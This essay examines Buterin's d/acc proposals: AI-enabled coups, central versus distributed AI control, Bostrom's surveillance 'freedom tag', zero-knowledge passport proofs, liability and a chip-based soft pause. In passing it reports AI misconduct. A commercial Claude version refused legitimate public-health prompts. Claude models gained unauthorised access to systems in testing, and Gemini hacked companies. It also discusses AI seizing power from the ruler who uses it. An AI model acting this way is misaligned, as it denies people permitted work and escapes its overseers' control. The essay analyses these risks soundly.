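Buterin's emperor needs machines that obey him, and it is far from certain that he would get them. The California court noted, as an undisputed fact, that language models can diverge from their makers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Refusals can also be accidental. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A company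 could deliberately train models to refuse unlawful orders, which would give robot soldiers something like the conscience that Buterin fears will be lost. But a dictator who controlled the training could remove it.

Machines that disobeyed a ruler for reasons of their own would be little comfort to his subjects. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power makes it much easier for the AI to seize power instead, because he has to trust it and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. This might deter a prudent general, but a desperate one might go ahead anyway, and his country could end up with the first of Buterin's three dangers instead of the last.

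The regime's opponents may have AI too. It could help them find informers, get round censorship, break into government systems and organise with fewer people, so that fewer could betray them. This would help most while the government still depended on human soldiers, because opponents who could reach those soldiers might persuade them to stay in barracks. They would have to defeat robots by hacking or force, and the government would own most of the computers and nearly all of the weapons.

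## Why d/acc rejects central control of AI, and what it would build

Putting AI under a single trusted authority is one way to keep it away from a would-be dictator and under human control. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin discusses several versions of this idea. Governments could license a few developers and shut out everyone else. Countries could build superintelligent AI together in one multinational consortium, a proposal known as MAGIC. Or a group could build an AI for a "pivotal act", a single intervention that leaves humans in charge of a safer world, after which the AI would stop. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin suggested that such an act might be to build every defence on d/acc's list and burn the world's chip farms, which would gain a couple more decades.

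Buterin accepts that plans like these might lower the risk of extinction. A single developer has nobody to race against, and one project is easier to switch off than a hundred. But the developer would need enough power to stop everyone else from building AI, and it would have the best AI itself. He thinks a consortium that succeeded would have a natural path to becoming a minimal world government. This could be how a ruler goes from controlling one country to controlling the world, a step missing from his warning. People who feared AI might set up the world authority voluntarily, for good reasons, and later be unable to remove whoever had taken it over.

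### The OpenAI board and nine polls

Buterin's example of a small group with too much power is the OpenAI board of November 2023. When the board tried to fire Sam Altman, it acted on secret information and would not explain itself until employees threatened a mass resignation. Buterin thinks the board's structure was well meant but looks like an "abject failure". He counts five people on the board, the same number he imagines using AI to control a whole country.

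The affair also shows how having to delegate limits the people in charge. The board lost because it could not run the company without its staff. If AI had done their jobs, the threat to resign would have been empty, and the directors might well have won. But their defeat restored the chief executive whom the board existed to check, rather than spreading power more widely, so the case is better evidence against secretive boards than for having no board.

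Buterin ran polls on three platforms to find out whether people would trust any single group with advanced AI. Respondents chose between delaying it by ten years for everyone and giving one group a monopoly with a ten-year head start. Depending on the poll, that group was a corporation, a government or a multinational body. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

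Buterin admits that the samples were small but argues that the uniform results make up for it. Polling similar audiences nine times does make a fluke less likely, but it doesn't reduce the bias in who answers. The respondents chose to take part, and people who follow the founder of a blockchain probably distrust central authorities more than most. Some may also have voted in several of the polls. The results are strong evidence of what Buterin's followers think but very weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

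Buterin therefore suggests that an outright ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing if governments also required developers to release permitted models as open source, so that anyone could inspect, copy and change them. Such a ban would apply to everyone equally but would still need enforcement.

### The freedom tag

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gives a reason why people might one day need an authority that sees everything. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main thought experiment, anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Nuclear bombs turned out to be much harder to make,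 which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, and no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

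If a black ball let any individual kill millions, the police would have to stop every attempt, because punishing the culprit afterwards would be too late. Bostrom therefore imagines a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. He estimates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money by making ordinary crime much harder.

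Governments might have to build the surveillance system before they had proof that they needed it. It would take years to build, but if a blogger explained how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, they would have only hours or days to respond. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that even this might make oppression more likely. He doesn't recommend the tag or judge whether its benefits would outweigh its risks. Much like Buterin with his emperor, he also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology captured it, political progress might end for good.

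There is some reason to doubt that a black ball is coming. The economist Robin Hanson's reply, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. It also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. Members of those teams can refuse to take part or reveal the plan. These arguments are less reassuring about biology, because a virus copies itself. Buterin points out that someone can already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and have the result within five days.

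In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies so that people can identify the dangerous ones in advance. Governments could then guard a few laboratories instead of watching everyone, but the map might also help an attacker.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin leaned towards thinking that centralisation is worrying but may be the lesser of two evils. He worries most about AI escaping human control, and almost as much about totalitarianism. He suspects that people disagree about AI largely because they differ in how much they trust authority. He traces his own trust to growing up in Australia, under one of the more benevolent governments, to which Buterin replied that he is "from Mother Russia".

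### When the centre is the danger

Buterin also told Wiblin that many people might accept a world dictatorship by their own government. He asked them to imagine instead that the world was handed to a major government chosen at random, which could be American, Russian or Chinese. Even if supporters of a consortium designed it carefully, they could not choose who would run it in fifty years.

In *d/acc* (2025), a sequel to his first essay, Buterin addresses freedom directly. He objects to central control because "the center is often itself the source of risk", and gives examples from covid. Several governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, and this research may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccination provoked a backlash that may last for decades.

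Some of these examples are stronger than others. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from, and the failures of large institutions don't show that thousands of unsupervised laboratories would be safer. His point about militaries bears more directly on AI. He thinks they are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster. Governments exempt their own militaries from safety rules by default, so a central authority might restrict everyone else and leave militaries, the users he fears most, unrestricted.

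The main alternative to a central authority is to have many companies and countries build AI, so that none can dominate. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI" and admits that it may be unstable. He has seen in Ethereum how much work it takes to maintain such a balance. Its developers want no single piece of software to run more than half the network, but one program, Prysm, once ran over 70% of it. Prysm's share fell below 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it.

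AI could be harder to balance, because it might help to improve itself. If every system's capability grows at the same fixed percentage rate, a 10% lead stays a 10% lead. But if the growth rate rises in proportion to capability *x*, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², the lead widens. A system that starts 10% ahead is 22% ahead by the time its rival has doubled in capability, and 11 times as capable by the time its rival has grown tenfold. Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this, and rivals can close a gap by copying or theft. Buterin's worst case is a single discovery that lets its owner make all the other discoveries before anyone else.

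Even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs could leave humans as pets. Buterin would rather have engineers build AI as tools that people direct closely, and eventually connect human brains to computers so that people become superintelligent themselves. Wiblin compares this to building an aeroplane around a bird, which would only slow the aeroplane down. Buterin replies that intelligence may differ from flight, partly because AI learns from what humans have written and filmed.

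### Technology that works like mountains

The constructive side of d/acc starts from the example of Switzerland and Zomia, which were protected by mountains. The Swiss settle major questions by referendum, and according to *My techno-optimism*, many of them don't know who the president is. Buterin sees the open steppes of Eurasia as the opposite case. Islands resemble Switzerland because the sea lets in traders more easily than invaders.

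Buterin wants inventions that work like mountains, which protect whoever lives on them, are little use for attacking anyone else and need no ruler's permission to work. Defence alone is not enough. Castles, which he names as the kind of defence he does not want, were good defences but helped feudal lords stay in power.

Buterin's list includes cleaner indoor air, open-source vaccines that local laboratories can make, satellite internet, secure operating systems and Community Notes. Community Notes attaches corrections to posts on X, formerly Twitter, when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. Most of these inventions would limit surveillance only indirectly, by removing emergencies that lead people to accept more control. If vaccines arrived within a month of an outbreak, fewer people would want the state to pursue the infected. If computers were hard to hack, governments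 would have less reason to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

It is unclear who would pay for all this. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin leaves open how markets would have to change to fund the right technologies. Buterin conceded in *d/acc* that companies still kept the leading projects in most of these fields proprietary. To fund open ones, he proposes that jurors compare a small sample of projects in pairs, and that competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to the rest.

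### Proving citizenship without giving a name

Cryptography is the part of d/acc that resists surveillance most directly. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Buterin's example is a passport. Suppose that a website wants to hold a vote among the citizens of one country, with one vote each, and does not need to know who they are. One design works like this:

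1. The passport office signs the data in each passport's chip with a secret key. Anybody can check the signature with a matching public key, but an ordinary check means showing the data.
2. The citizen's phone checks the signature privately. It then encodes the steps of the check as polynomials, which satisfy a certain equation everywhere only if every step is correct.
3. The website tests the equation at a random point. If the citizen has cheated, the equation holds at so few of the possible points that the test almost certainly fails. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials stop the test from revealing anything about the passport.
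4. The phone scrambles a secret number and the name of the vote into a code. The same citizen always gets the same code in one vote, so the website can reject a second ballot. The next vote produces a different code, so nobody can link the two.

If the phone derives the secret from the passport data alone, the passport office can work out the same code and find out how the citizen voted. Citizens are safer if they register once with a secret of their own, because the office may then learn who registered but not how they voted.

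Thousands of people have already used these proofs through Zupass, an application that lets them prove they hold a conference ticket without revealing anything else about themselves.

But cryptography does not hide a face from a street camera, and d/acc has nothing that would protect a crowd in Moscow as well as the Alps protected the Swiss. Buterin had hoped for the compromise that David Friedman predicts in *Future Imperfect*, with more surveillance in person and more privacy online. He now sees online privacy as far from guaranteed, because many sites require people to log in and block services that hide their location. Bostrom notes that complete physical surveillance would defeat online privacy too, since a camera could record what is on the screen without anyone having to break the encryption. A government can also refuse to issue passports or ban websites that accept anonymous proofs.

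### If AI arrives before the defences

Many of d/acc's defences could take decades to build, and AI may arrive much sooner. Buterin calls this the most compelling argument against his first essay. If AI that matches humans is three years away and superintelligence another three, people need to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up beneficial technology. His forecasts in 2024 ranged from five years to 500. In *d/acc*, he sets out the regulation he would support if the short forecasts were right.

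Buterin prefers liability, which would let people sue over harm that AI caused. He thinks rules that name a technical threshold go out of date quickly. A failed Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million. Buterin would put much of the liability on users, because they decide what to do with an AI, but he accepts that many could not pay for a catastrophe. Developers and the companies that offer their models as a service could therefore be liable too. The owners of any equipment that an AI took over and used to do catastrophic harm could also be liable, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

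One advantage of liability, as the research institute LawAI points out, is that people don't need to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it a useful tool in testimony published on openparliament.ca, but said it did not resolve his larger concerns. One general system can help to discover drugs, hack computers and develop dangerous compounds, so rules for a single industry fit it badly. Courts also cannot award damages after human extinction or restrain a ruler who controls the judges. Buterin concedes that liability does not solve the problem of militaries and others who are above the law.

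If Buterin were convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would support a soft pause, which is the ability to cut global computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would need digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused, the hardware would stop. The signatures would not name particular machines, so the bodies would have to authorise all of them or none.

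Calls for a pause have since grown more urgent. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four cases during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies. The paper urges developers to stop making more powerful systems for now. Without something like Buterin's chips, each developer would have to trust its rivals to stop too.

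### Would the pause create a new centre?

Buterin's scheme would create a central authority, but one with an unusually narrow power. Its three bodies could stop industrial AI, but they could not choose who ran it or see what anybody did with it. A licensing authority, by contrast, can favour one company over another. Buterin's scheme would also limit every country equally, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits.

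Once hospitals and banks depend on AI, the power to shut it down still gives its holder great leverage. Anyone who captured one of the three bodies could extort the world by threatening a shutdown. If each body had an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing to sign in a given year, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 3%. Letting machines run on any two signatures would cut that to about 0.03%, but two bodies would then have to refuse before a dangerous system stopped. Buterin's version requires all three signatures, accepting more wrongful shutdowns so that a dangerous system can be stopped sooner.

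Chip makers would have power too. Buterin argues that a lock in the hardware makes it hard to exempt particular users, and suggests random inspections. But a state with its own factories could leave the lock out of its army's machines, and inspectors would find out only if they could enter military sites. Machines built before the scheme would have no lock. A government might also keep its existing surveillance running on the 1 to 10% of computing power that remained.

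Buterin calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". He expects a laptop to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, and controlling laptops would require the intrusive policing he wants to avoid. A pause would therefore help mainly if people used the time to build defences.

### Companies and mobs

In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Buterin extends his worry about governments to companies and mobs, and proposes forced sharing of technology. A law might make a company publish its designs after a few years or let rivals' products connect to its own. With AI, this could keep followers from falling far behind, which would slow the runaway lead that makes competing systems unstable.

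However, only a strong government could force a powerful company to share, and that government might exempt itself. Sharing the police's face-recognition tools with everyone could also let a mob trace a stranger from a photograph as easily as the police can. And if the technology were one of Bostrom's black balls, sharing would give it to the few people willing to use it, so it would be much safer to build the defences first.
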